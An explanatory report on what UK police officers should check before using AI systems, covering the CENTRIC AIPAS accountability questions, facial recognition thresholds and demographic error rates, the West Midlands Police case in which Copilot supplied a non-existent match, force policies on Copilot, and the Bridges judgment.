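# What police officers should check before using an AI system: permitted use, training, overruling and escalation

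## The questions an officer should be able to answer, and where they come from

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to compare faces, summarise documents, estimate the risk a person poses and watch crowds for wanted people. The UK government defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An officer must then decide whether to act on the output and is accountable for that decision.

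*Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from the British research centre CENTRIC, lists questions an officer should be able to answer before using an AI system. The officer should know whether the system is doing the job it was built for, whether the force has approved this use, and whether they have the training to run it lawfully. They should also know when to reject its output and when a concern is serious enough to take to someone with the power to stop the system.

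### Four kinds of police AI

In a face search, an investigator submits a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera after a theft. Software compares it with a database of police photographs and returns possible identities. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because the search happens after the event. The software gives each candidate a similarity score, which is a measure of how alike the two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

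Generative AI produces text or other content. A detective who takes over an old case might use it to summarise the file. The UK government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists case-file summaries among the uses with high potential, along with transcribing witness statements and translating documents. Errors in this output can be hard to see. For example, a summary may omit the one statement that helps the defence, and the reader would have to open the file to notice.

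Risk scoring turns data about a person or a place into a number or a grade. In CENTRIC's example, a system labels a person in custody a flight risk. Police refuse bail, and neither the detainee nor their lawyer gets a clear reason that they could challenge.

The last kind raises alerts automatically. In live facial recognition, cameras scan people as they pass and software compares their faces with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. Suffolk Constabulary ran three such operations in August 2026, and its cameras recorded 82,590 faces, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The force reported four arrests, but two came during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts, so the number of arrests is a poor guide to what the software contributed. Suffolk's officers verify an alert before they act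 on it, but they must do so while the person is still walking past. An investigator with a list of candidates from a face search usually has longer.

### Operators, recipients and chief officers

The person who runs a system is often not the person who acts on its output. An operator is the officer or staff member who picks the image, runs the search and reads the results. A recipient acts on an output that someone else produced.

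A wrongful arrest in January 2026 shows why the difference matters. A retrospective search incorrectly linked Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. Hampshire Constabulary officers arrested Choudhury, and police held him for nearly ten hours. According to Biometric Update, Thames Valley Police later acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest. Choudhury is claiming damages from both forces.

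The arresting officers in such a case are recipients. Unless somebody tells them, they do not know how good the original image was, how high the match scored or who else was on the list. They may hear only that there is a match and that a colleague has checked it. An operator can answer most questions about a search from the screen, but a recipient has to realise there is something to ask and then ask it.

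The chief officer ranks above both and approves the system. In England and Wales, each chief officer decides when and how the force will use AI, weighing cost, accuracy, training, lawfulness and public acceptance, and answers to an elected Police and Crime Commissioner. A new national centre, PoliceAI, will test products and advise forces on them. According to the government's factsheet, chief officers, not PoliceAI, will judge whether using a tool is ethical and take operational decisions on what a model produces.

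### The AIPAS guidance and its questions for users

The Centre of Excellence in Terrorism, Resilience, Intelligence and Organised Crime Research (CENTRIC) leads AIPAS, a publicly funded project on accountability for AI in policing and security. The May 2025 guidance is usually called AIPAS, after the project. Its nine authors include P. Saskia Bayerl, CENTRIC director Babak Akhgar, and Fraser Sampson, a former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The Metropolitan Police Service, which uses live facial recognition heavily, is one of the project's partners.

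The authors drew on Delphi studies, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and revise their views after seeing one another's answers. They also consulted police practitioners and specialists in data protection and procurement. In describing their method, they do not mention testing the finished questions with officers at work. The list therefore reflects informed professional opinion about what users ought to know, and does not show that users who know these things make fewer mistakes.

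The guidance has eight themes:

- the AI system itself
- data
- laws and regulations
- risk assessment and management
- oversight and redress
- stakeholders
- evidence of accountability
- adaptability and learning

CENTRIC sets separate questions for chief officers, "AI users" and oversight bodies under each of eight themes. Under the theme on the system itself, a chief officer has to show a need for the system and consider what would happen without it. An oversight body has to judge whether the system achieves its stated purpose lawfully and effectively. Users get twelve questions under this theme and 49 in total.

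That is a lot to expect of a constable, and some of the questions are clearly meant for other people, such as whether the force's IT infrastructure can support the system and whether there is a strategy for processing updates. They are on the list because CENTRIC's glossary defines an AI user as any individual or department that deploys, operates or relies on the outputs of a system, including people involved in buying it. A force that adopts the list has to work out who should answer each question.

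The questions that matter most to the individual officer are grouped under the first theme. Two of them are whether the system is being used in the settings and circumstances for which it was designed, and whether it is being used in those the police organisation has authorised. Both are needed, despite their similar wording, because the answer to one can be yes while the other is no. A face-search system may work well on a task that nobody has approved. CENTRIC gives the hypothetical example of a force that introduces such a system for serious crime and later uses it on peaceful protesters. A chief officer may also approve a use for which the system has never been properly tested. An officer can check authorisation against the force's own policy, but checking the design requires information from the supplier or whoever tested the product.

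Police can use a system unlawfully even when its purpose is legitimate. The Metropolitan Police kept a Gangs Violence Matrix to identify and assess people involved in gang violence. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, accepted that the database had a legitimate purpose but found that the force had applied it unlawfully and more widely than necessary. The force removed hundreds of people from the matrix and eventually scrapped it.

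On intervention, CENTRIC asks whether users know when and how to overrule the system's decisions or recommendations, and when to escalate concerns about its behaviour. Officers overrule the system to stop a wrong output from being acted on, for example by not arresting someone because of a bad match. They escalate because later outputs may be wrong too. An officer who discards a bad match every week but never reports the problem is overruling competently but failing to escalate. Elsewhere, the guidance makes users responsible for final decisions and tells them not to defer accountability to the system. The organisation has to record whether wrong outcomes can be fully reversed, as when a bad summary is deleted, or not, as when someone has been held in a cell.

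CENTRIC asks whether users have had sufficient training to be authorised to use the system and to operate it lawfully, which makes training a condition of access. Users should also have the information they need for the particular task, which a course taken a year earlier may not supply. For staff who never use the system, CENTRIC recommends only a general awareness, like the awareness of fire safety that workforces already have. It is not obvious which standard applies to officers who make arrests based on matches other people have run, since they may never log in to the system themselves.

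Finally, users have to consider whether their audit trail adequately records their decisions about inputs and outputs, and the decisions they base on those outputs. A system can log the search automatically, but not why an officer believed the result. Unless the officer writes that down, a later reviewer will find the match and the arrest but not the reasoning that connects them.

CENTRIC describes the guidance as a tool for self-audit. Users answer for themselves, with no pass mark and no instructions for what should follow a "no". A supervisor can still easily verify some answers, such as whether a training record exists or whether a policy names the permitted uses. It is harder to verify that an officer knows when to overrule the system, because the officer can sincerely claim to know and be mistaken, and the mistake will show only when the system produces a bad output. CENTRIC seems aware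 of the danger of box-ticking, since it writes that forces must "progress beyond minimum compliance checklists", but a list of questions to which the respectable answer is always yes encourages box-ticking.

### Other frameworks, and whom they address

Three other documents cover some of the same ground, and all three speak mainly to organisations.

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's police forces, issued its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* in 2023. Under its principles, forces that buy, develop or introduce AI should obey the law, be as open as possible by default, let outsiders examine the algorithm and its data, and make sure the system can give some explanation of its output. Where AI affects the public, a human must make the final decision, and there must be a way to stop a system that goes wrong. The Covenant applies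 to individual officers only indirectly. It requires forces to have policies that keep users from accepting outputs uncritically, but this principle does not tell an officer what to check.

The Responsible AI Checklist comes from the NPCC and PROBabLE Futures, an academic project. Members of the team also answered the government's consultation on facial recognition law. Their response, *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026), describes a group with technical, operational, legal and social expertise. The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) recommends the Checklist to forces assessing an AI product or a particular application of one, and suggests that data ethics committees use it to scrutinise projects. The Checklist's case studies give examples of red, orange and green flags, which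 makes it closer to a grading scheme than anything in the AIPAS guidance. However, it grades the technology, and the people who need it are those deciding whether to buy it.

INTERPOL and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, published their *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It is for police agencies worldwide and contains principles, a workbook, an organisational roadmap, and questionnaires on an agency's readiness and a system's risks. An officer might learn a good deal from it, but the questionnaires are for the agency to complete.

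Of the four, then, only the AIPAS guidance addresses a substantial set of questions to the user as such. None of them is law.

### The law behind the questions

No single statute governs police AI in the UK. The Data Protection Act 2018 controls how forces handle personal data and has a separate part for law enforcement. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects rights including the right to private life. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 requires reasonable grounds for an arrest, regardless of what a computer has suggested. Investigatory powers legislation also applies to covert uses. The Equality Act 2010 obliges public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. In *Bridges*, decided in 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it deployed live facial recognition, because it had not taken reasonable steps to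 find out whether the system was biased. There was no clear evidence that it was.

For facial recognition, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) acknowledges that the existing requirements are spread across "a vast patchwork system". On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law, a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the formal response to the consultation, adds that the framework will include specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use these technologies. These obligations could turn some of CENTRIC's questions into legal duties. According to Digital Policy Alert, the consultation proposed a framework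 that would apply to England and Wales, and to the whole UK on matters reserved to the UK Parliament.

These are still proposals. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in October that the Police Reform Bill would contain the new framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In mid-November the current commissioner, William Webster, was still waiting for ministers to lay the Bill before Parliament. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the direction but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. On 1 December a committee of MPs was taking evidence on the wider police reforms, according to the Association of Police and Crime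 Commissioners' *Public confidence is central to national police reform*. The government had not introduced the Bill by early December 2026, so officers still work under the existing patchwork.

The European Union has gone further, at least in law. Its AI Act of 2024 classes many police systems as high-risk, including remote facial recognition and tools that assess how likely a person is to offend. The duties it places on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, closely resemble the AIPAS questions. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the logs, and suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk.

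Police forces in the EU do not have to meet these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that law enforcement systems are among those affected. If a system is already in service by then, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring it into line, unless its design changes significantly after December 2027, in which case the rules apply at once. The amendments also soften a duty relevant to training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to *ensure* that it was sufficient.

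The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They include a ban on using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and tight limits on police use of live facial recognition in public places. These rules don't bind British officers in their ordinary work, but CENTRIC warns that forces may have to follow them when working with agencies in Europe.

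## Is the system being used for what it was designed to do?

The designed use of an AI system is the purpose, inputs and conditions for which its supplier built and tested it. An officer who asks only whether a product is "for police use" will nearly always get a yes. Five narrower questions are more useful:

- What task did the supplier build it for? Look in the supplier's instructions and the force's impact assessment.
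- What input does it need? Look in the user guide, or failing that at the kind of material the testers used.
- What settings is it running at? The operator can look or ask the system's administrator. A recipient has to ask the operator.
- On which people, and in what places, did anyone test it? Look for an independent test report.
- Is the output a lead, a draft or evidence? Look in the force's policy on the system.

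Article 26(1) of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the information users need to interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must also include specifications for the input data and results for particular groups of people. Once the duty applies to police forces in December 2027, an officer in the EU should be able to find most of the five answers in one document, though a vaguely worded purpose will still allow many uses. British officers have to gather the answers from test reports, force policies and colleagues.

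### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police was preparing for a Europa League match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city council's Safety Advisory Group had to consider whether the visiting fans could attend. The force first planned for them to attend. It changed its mind mainly because of its assessment of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs.

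Some of what the force believed about Amsterdam came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot that can search the web. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for keeping the fans out. The force's operation commander replied the next day with a letter describing the disorder as well organised and targeted at Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee found that the letter contained questionable information and that part of it came from an AI search. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters any tickets.

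The group met again on 24 October for what its chair called a wholly fresh consideration. In a written report for the meeting, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. There was no such match. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee had attributed the claim to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The term means false content that a generative system produces as fluently as true content.

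The West Ham fixture can't have caused the ban, because it first appeared in material defending the decision after it had been made. The claims about Amsterdam are more troubling, because some of the AI-derived material reached the chair six days before the decision.

Copilot was only one source of error. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and traced one, the fixture, to the chatbot. The report also put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 to the force in connection with a match in Paris. According to the report, Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police knew of one person who went into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing view, had influenced the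 force's assessment. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence structure, where it might have been checked.

Senior officers repeated some of the false claims about Amsterdam in oral evidence to MPs and gave the wrong explanation for the West Ham match. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He corrected this by letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before he gave evidence in January, but noted that others in the force knew by then. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

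### Testing a chatbot for a particular job

A general-purpose chatbot has no single designed use, so it is hard to say whether the force used Copilot for something outside its design. A laboratory can test face search by running thousands of searches with known answers and counting the mistakes. But a chatbot accepts almost any text, so its supplier cannot test every task users might try, and good results on one task are weak evidence about another. For example, a chatbot that drafts a decent letter to a victim may still be a bad source on European football.

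The force therefore has to define the purpose itself, narrowly enough that somebody could check the answers. For example, "List the club's last five matches in the UK, with the date and a source for each" can be tested because it has a right answer that is on public record, whereas "Research Maccabi Tel Aviv" is too broad to test.

Whoever runs the test should then ask the chatbot questions they already know the answers to. They should include some that have no true answer, such as the score in a match between two clubs that have never met. Otherwise the test would show how often the chatbot gets facts wrong, but not how often it makes something up when there is nothing to find, which is what happened in Birmingham. An officer can test its summaries on an old case file they know well, and should count omissions as well as false statements.

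The acceptable error rate depends on how the answer will be used. If an analyst will check each fixture against the competition's own records, an occasional invented one wastes a few minutes. The same error rate is unacceptable in a document that goes straight to a decision-maker. A successful test also applies only to the version tested, because suppliers replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

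The fault in Birmingham lay largely in the checking, whatever the tool. In the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, an MP called it extraordinary that the force had not cross-checked the information, "whether from AI or elsewhere". A look at West Ham's results for 2023 would have exposed the error before anyone outside the force saw it. But officers cannot check everything with equal care, and they can learn from a test run in advance which kinds of answer need the most.

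### The picture that goes into a face search

Face search has a specific purpose, so an officer's doubts will usually be about the image and the settings. The best public evidence on both is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The database is a national intelligence system that holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they have detained.

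The laboratory used custody-style portraits, selfies, and other photographs from phones and digital cameras of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It added one portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images, then searched the combined set for the volunteers. With no threshold applied, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

That near-perfect result came from good pictures, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Investigators mostly submit stills from CCTV, doorbells, dashcams and social media. The National Physical Laboratory did not test images of that kind, and it warned that scores can change with image quality. Its result is therefore very weak evidence of how well the system would work on an image of a hooded figure filmed from above at night.

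Inspectors who examined retrospective facial recognition in 2026 found police uploading blurred photographs and frames with several faces in them, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of facial recognition arrest risks*. Even in the laboratory, a small face in the background could produce a false recognition. An operator can guard against this by cropping the image to one face. The Cognitec software also lets the user mark the eyes by hand and run the search again.

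A facial recognition search can miss someone because the stored image of them is poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reported that a Scottish review found a "sizeable portion" of the custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic facial recognition. A search that finds nobody is therefore poor evidence that the person has no police record. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reported that the Information Commissioner's Office has recommended that forces set and use standards for image quality. An officer can at least ask whether the force has a standard and whether the image met it.

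### What the threshold does

The threshold is the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match. Raising it means the software reports fewer strangers who look like the person being sought, but it also misses that person more often, perhaps because the light was bad or the person has aged. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

The laboratory measured this trade-off with two sets of searches. In the first, the person in the picture was in the database, and the laboratory counted how often the search returned them. In the second, the person was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false match.

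| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, all | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds eight correct matches per thousand searches of the first kind and about 300 false matches per thousand searches of the second kind.

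These errors affect some groups more than others. At 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. The ratio is imprecise because the volunteers included only 60 Black women and the rate for White women was close to zero, but the differences between ethnic groups at this setting were far too large to be chance. The rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. At the stricter threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but some differences remained. The software missed about 13% of the Black people it should have found and 2% of the Asian people.

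A false match harms the person whose database photograph is shown to an investigator, not the person in the original picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity.

The chance that a particular match is wrong depends not only on the false match rates in the table but also on how often the people police search for are in the database. Suppose an officer runs 1,000 searches at 0.80. If half of the people are in the database, the software will find about 495 of them and return false matches for about 14 of the others. If only a tenth are, it will find 99 and return false matches for 24, so about one in five of the searches that produce a result will point only to the wrong person. Police rarely know in advance what share of the people they search for are in the database.

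An outsider also cannot tell which row of the table applies, because the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say what threshold is in use, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. Based on the laboratory's figures, this implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches begin to increase.

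After the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024, the Council adopted a stricter threshold. It reversed the change within weeks because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. DESIblitz reported that the Council's lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

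The drop is much steeper than the laboratory results suggest, since searches with good pictures still found 92% of the right people at 0.90. Some of the lost results must have been false matches, but others were probably correct matches from poor images, which tend to score low. Without knowing the proportions, one cannot say how much the stricter setting hindered detective work. The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and says that police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. The new national system was still being planned when the inspectorate reported in November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

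Forces are more open about live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both use a threshold of 0.64, and that South Wales allows a lower one only with a full written rationale. Essex Police has used 0.55, but this is not necessarily less strict, because Essex had a different supplier and scores from different algorithms are not on the same scale. It is more useful to compare the setting on the screen with the settings at which that version of the product was tested.

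### Tested on whom, and where

The Police National Database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the laboratory's test. A larger database is more likely to contain a face that resembles someone who isn't in it, so at the same threshold false matches should be more common in real searches. Computer Weekly reported that in an earlier test NEC's NeoFace, a rival product, falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 images and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000.

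The make-up of the test database was also artificial. It held equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women, whereas White men accounted for about 70% of arrests among those groups in the figures the laboratory cites. This design is good for comparing groups fairly, but it does not predict how many people from each group will appear in a detective's results.

Police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition in 2026. They planned to use NEC's software and relied on British and American tests of it, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). Their threshold also came from British experience. The Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) includes plans to consult Aboriginal communities but no mention of testing the software on Aboriginal people. The British volunteers were Asian, Black,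 White, or of mixed or other ethnicity. The software may work just as well on Aboriginal faces, but an officer in Perth could not have learned that from the tests.

The force promised to review false alerts for demographic patterns after each deployment. This is sensible, but it will have few false alerts to review for a long time. In London, eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras falsely flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but a test on ten cases could easily miss a real bias.

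### What an alert is worth to the officer who receives it

The Western Australian trial also shows that an error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against scans or alerts. Three months in, police had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Those eight errors amount to 0.0009% of scans but 3.8% of alerts.

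The trial ended on 31 October, and the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force publishes an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of scans that led to an incorrect alert, but 3.1% of the alerts were incorrect.

Both figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. A shopper walking past the van has about a one in 153,000 chance of being flagged by mistake. An officer deciding how to approach someone the system has flagged needs the error rate among alerts, because the 1.38 million faces that did not cause an alert are no longer relevant. About one in 32 of the 292 alerts was wrong.

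The error rate per scan would look tiny even if the alerts were nearly useless, because almost nobody who passes a camera is on the watchlist. If half of the 292 alerts had been wrong, the error rate per scan would still have been only about 0.01%. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that police should publish the error rates per scan and per alert, which would cost them nothing.

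The 3.1% is a rough average. One of the last 83 alerts was wrong, compared with eight of the first 209, and any single alert may be more or less reliable depending on its score, the light and the age of the stored photograph.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a third measure. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reported his argument that the true error rate will emerge only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. But convictions don't show whether the software identified people correctly. If the cameras correctly pick out a woman with an outstanding warrant and a court later acquits her, the identification was still right. The verdict depends on the strength of the case against her, which the software was not designed to assess.

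None of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest, according to the state's police commissioner, Col Blanch. Officers asked each person questions. Blanch compared an alert to a member of the public pointing out a suspect. The comparison is fair, because under the force's rules an alert is not by itself grounds for an arrest. The Home Office likewise treats results from the Police National Database as intelligence, not evidence, and requires investigators to corroborate them.

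People may drop the uncertainty from an output when they pass it on. A colleague may log an operator's "possible match" as "identified", much as a police report in Birmingham presented an unchecked search result as fact. The recipient should ask for the system's original wording.

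## Is this use authorised?

A use of an AI system is authorised if the police organisation has approved the system for that purpose, those people and those circumstances. The system can often do more than officers are authorised to use it for. For example, Microsoft Copilot can turn rough notes into a fluent witness statement, but officers in Kent are not allowed to use it for that.

In January, Kent Police (2026) published a procedure for Copilot with a table of examples. Officers may not use the chatbot to write a witness statement or improve its wording, or to produce the standard forms that make up a case file for prosecutors. They may give it a series of witness statements and ask for a timeline to use in a briefing. They may also use it to look for patterns in evidence and suggest lines of enquiry.

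The force decides when officers may use Copilot by where the text will end up, not by how hard the task is. Following guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), it keeps Copilot out of anything that forms part of the "evidential chain". Officers therefore cannot use it to tidy up a witness statement, even though that is probably easier for a chatbot than finding a pattern across twenty of them. The witness signs the statement as their own account, and a court may rely on its exact words. Officers can use Copilot for a briefing timeline because the timeline is a working aid.

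An officer could easily break this rule by accident. A detective who has used Copilot to make a timeline, as permitted, might paste two sentences of it into the case summary for the prosecutor, and Copilot would then have written part of a case paper. A mistaken timeline could also affect what officers ask a suspect in interview, so Kent is a little optimistic to treat this use as having no effect on the evidence.

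Permitted uses also come with conditions. Officers must check the output for accuracy. If the output is relevant to the case, they must keep it and list it on the schedule of unused material, which shows the defence what the police hold but do not plan to rely on. A detective who makes a timeline, uses it and then deletes it has broken these rules, even though making the timeline was permitted.

### Five layers of permission

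An officer needs authorisation at each of five levels, and authorisation at a lower level cannot make up for a lack of it at a higher one.

| Layer | What it settles | What an officer can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether police may do this at all, and on what conditions | The data protection impact assessment and the policy document that accompanies it |
| Force policy | Which tasks and data the force allows | The current AI policy, or the procedure for the particular tool |
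| The system | Whether the force has approved this product, and for what | The entry in the asset inventory or AI register |
| The deployment or search | Whether this operation or query has approval | The signed authorisation, or the recorded reason for the search |
| The individual | Whether this officer may use the system on this data | The officer's licence and role permissions, and the policing purpose |

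*R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal judgment, sets out what the Data Protection Act 2018 requires when police process sensitive data without consent. The processing must be strictly necessary for a law enforcement purpose and meet one of the conditions listed in the Act, and the force must already have an appropriate policy document. Sensitive data includes the measurements that facial recognition software takes from a face.

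The force works out in its impact assessment whether a face search is "strictly necessary" in the statutory sense. Few constables could judge this themselves, and nobody should expect them to, but they can check that an assessment exists and covers the intended use. If the assessment deals with finding suspects and the officer wants to identify a witness, the force's data protection officer is the person to ask.

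Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026), which covers both forces, requires staff to work through a decision flowchart before they use any large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They should choose Copilot or another Microsoft tool over the alternatives. Before entering personal, operational or sensitive police data, they must consult the information management team, complete an impact assessment and get sign-off from whoever owns the risk. To use a chatbot for an operational decision, or for a document that may reach the courts, they must also consult the force's lawyers and the people in charge of the relevant process.

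Forces differ on whether they authorise the same use. A detective might want Copilot to read ten witness statements and suggest lines of enquiry. Kent allows this, subject to checking and disclosure, while Surrey requires sign-off. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, reports that Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 on the condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. That condition ruled out entering the witness statements.

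Forces disagree about what happens to data entered into AI tools. Kent tells its staff that whatever they type into Copilot stays inside the force's secure IT environment. Surrey and Sussex warn that information put into tools "like Copilot" is not confidential and could become public. Both may be right about different versions or settings, but an officer who changes forces can't rely on the previous force's guidance. Kent also tells staff in joint teams to follow the policy of the force that employs them, so two detectives on the same case could be working under different rules.

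Surrey and Sussex require each AI system to be listed in the asset inventory, with its owner and a clear description of its approved use. They also keep a register of how they use AI, mainly to answer freedom of information requests. *Police AI Policies*, a set of model provisions for American police departments, would require each department to publish the authorised purposes of every system once a year. Officers and defence lawyers could then look them up without asking anyone.

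An officer may not realise that a product is AI. Surrey and Sussex Police suggest asking, for example, whether it translates languages, predicts risk or helps to decide which investigations come first. On that test, a translation app on an officer's phone needs approval just as a chatbot does.

Approval of a system does not authorise every deployment or search. The American provisions would require departments to state when staff may query personal data and whether they first need a particular ground, such as reasonable suspicion. In London, a senior officer must use a form to approve each deployment of live facial recognition.

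At Kent Police, what Copilot can search depends on the individual user's licence. Everyone has Copilot Chat, which can draw on public web pages and on documents the user attaches. Some staff also have a full licence, which lets Copilot search every email, message and file they already have permission to open. This makes old mistakes in file permissions more serious, because someone who was given access to a folder by accident might never have found it by browsing, but Copilot could show them its contents in answer to an ordinary question.

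A police system may let someone open a record they are not authorised to see. The IOPC's *Call handlers jailed for misusing police systems* describes an example that did not involve AI. Jessica Fitzhugh worked in Derbyshire's control room, where call handlers have access to confidential data. She admitted accessing information on police systems without authorisation and photographing material without permission, and in September 2026 a court jailed her for four months.

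### Why the law limits officers' discretion

Police officers need written rules on whom they may look for with live facial recognition cameras and where they may use them, although they make similar decisions in other police work without consulting a policy. The Court of Appeal explained in *Bridges* that these cameras are different because they automatically process sensitive biometric data from large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to the police.

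Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's cameras in Cardiff twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the force used the system about 50 times in two years and may have scanned 500,000 faces to look for people on watchlists of 400 to 800 names.

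Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". People must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how police will apply them, and the rules must limit officers' discretion. A general power to fight crime is not enough. Judges have accepted that a force's own policies can count as law if the force publishes them. Deploying facial recognition without a local policy may therefore be unlawful.

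The judges found that South Wales Police's policies left two questions open. The first was who could go on a watchlist. The force listed three objective categories (suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people), then added "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. Another of the force's documents omitted this last category, so an officer who checked both would have found different answers.

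The second question was where the cameras could go. The force could point only to a statement that it had deployed them at all kinds of events, including concerts, sports fixtures and events in indoor arenas. The judges observed that this described past deployments but set no rule for where the cameras could be used. For example, the force did not require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there. A senior commander usually made the decision, but this did not solve the problem because seniority does not limit a person's discretion.

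The judges also held that the two deployments were proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. The force still acted unlawfully, because its rules would also have allowed deployments that could not be justified. An officer can therefore have a good reason to use a system without being authorised to use it.

The more intrusive a police power is, the more precise the rules governing it must be. Police need little written authority to watch a street or take a photograph in public, but much more to keep people's fingerprints and DNA. The judges placed live facial recognition somewhere between the two. It was new and automated, it processed sensitive data, and nearly everyone it scanned was of no interest to the police.

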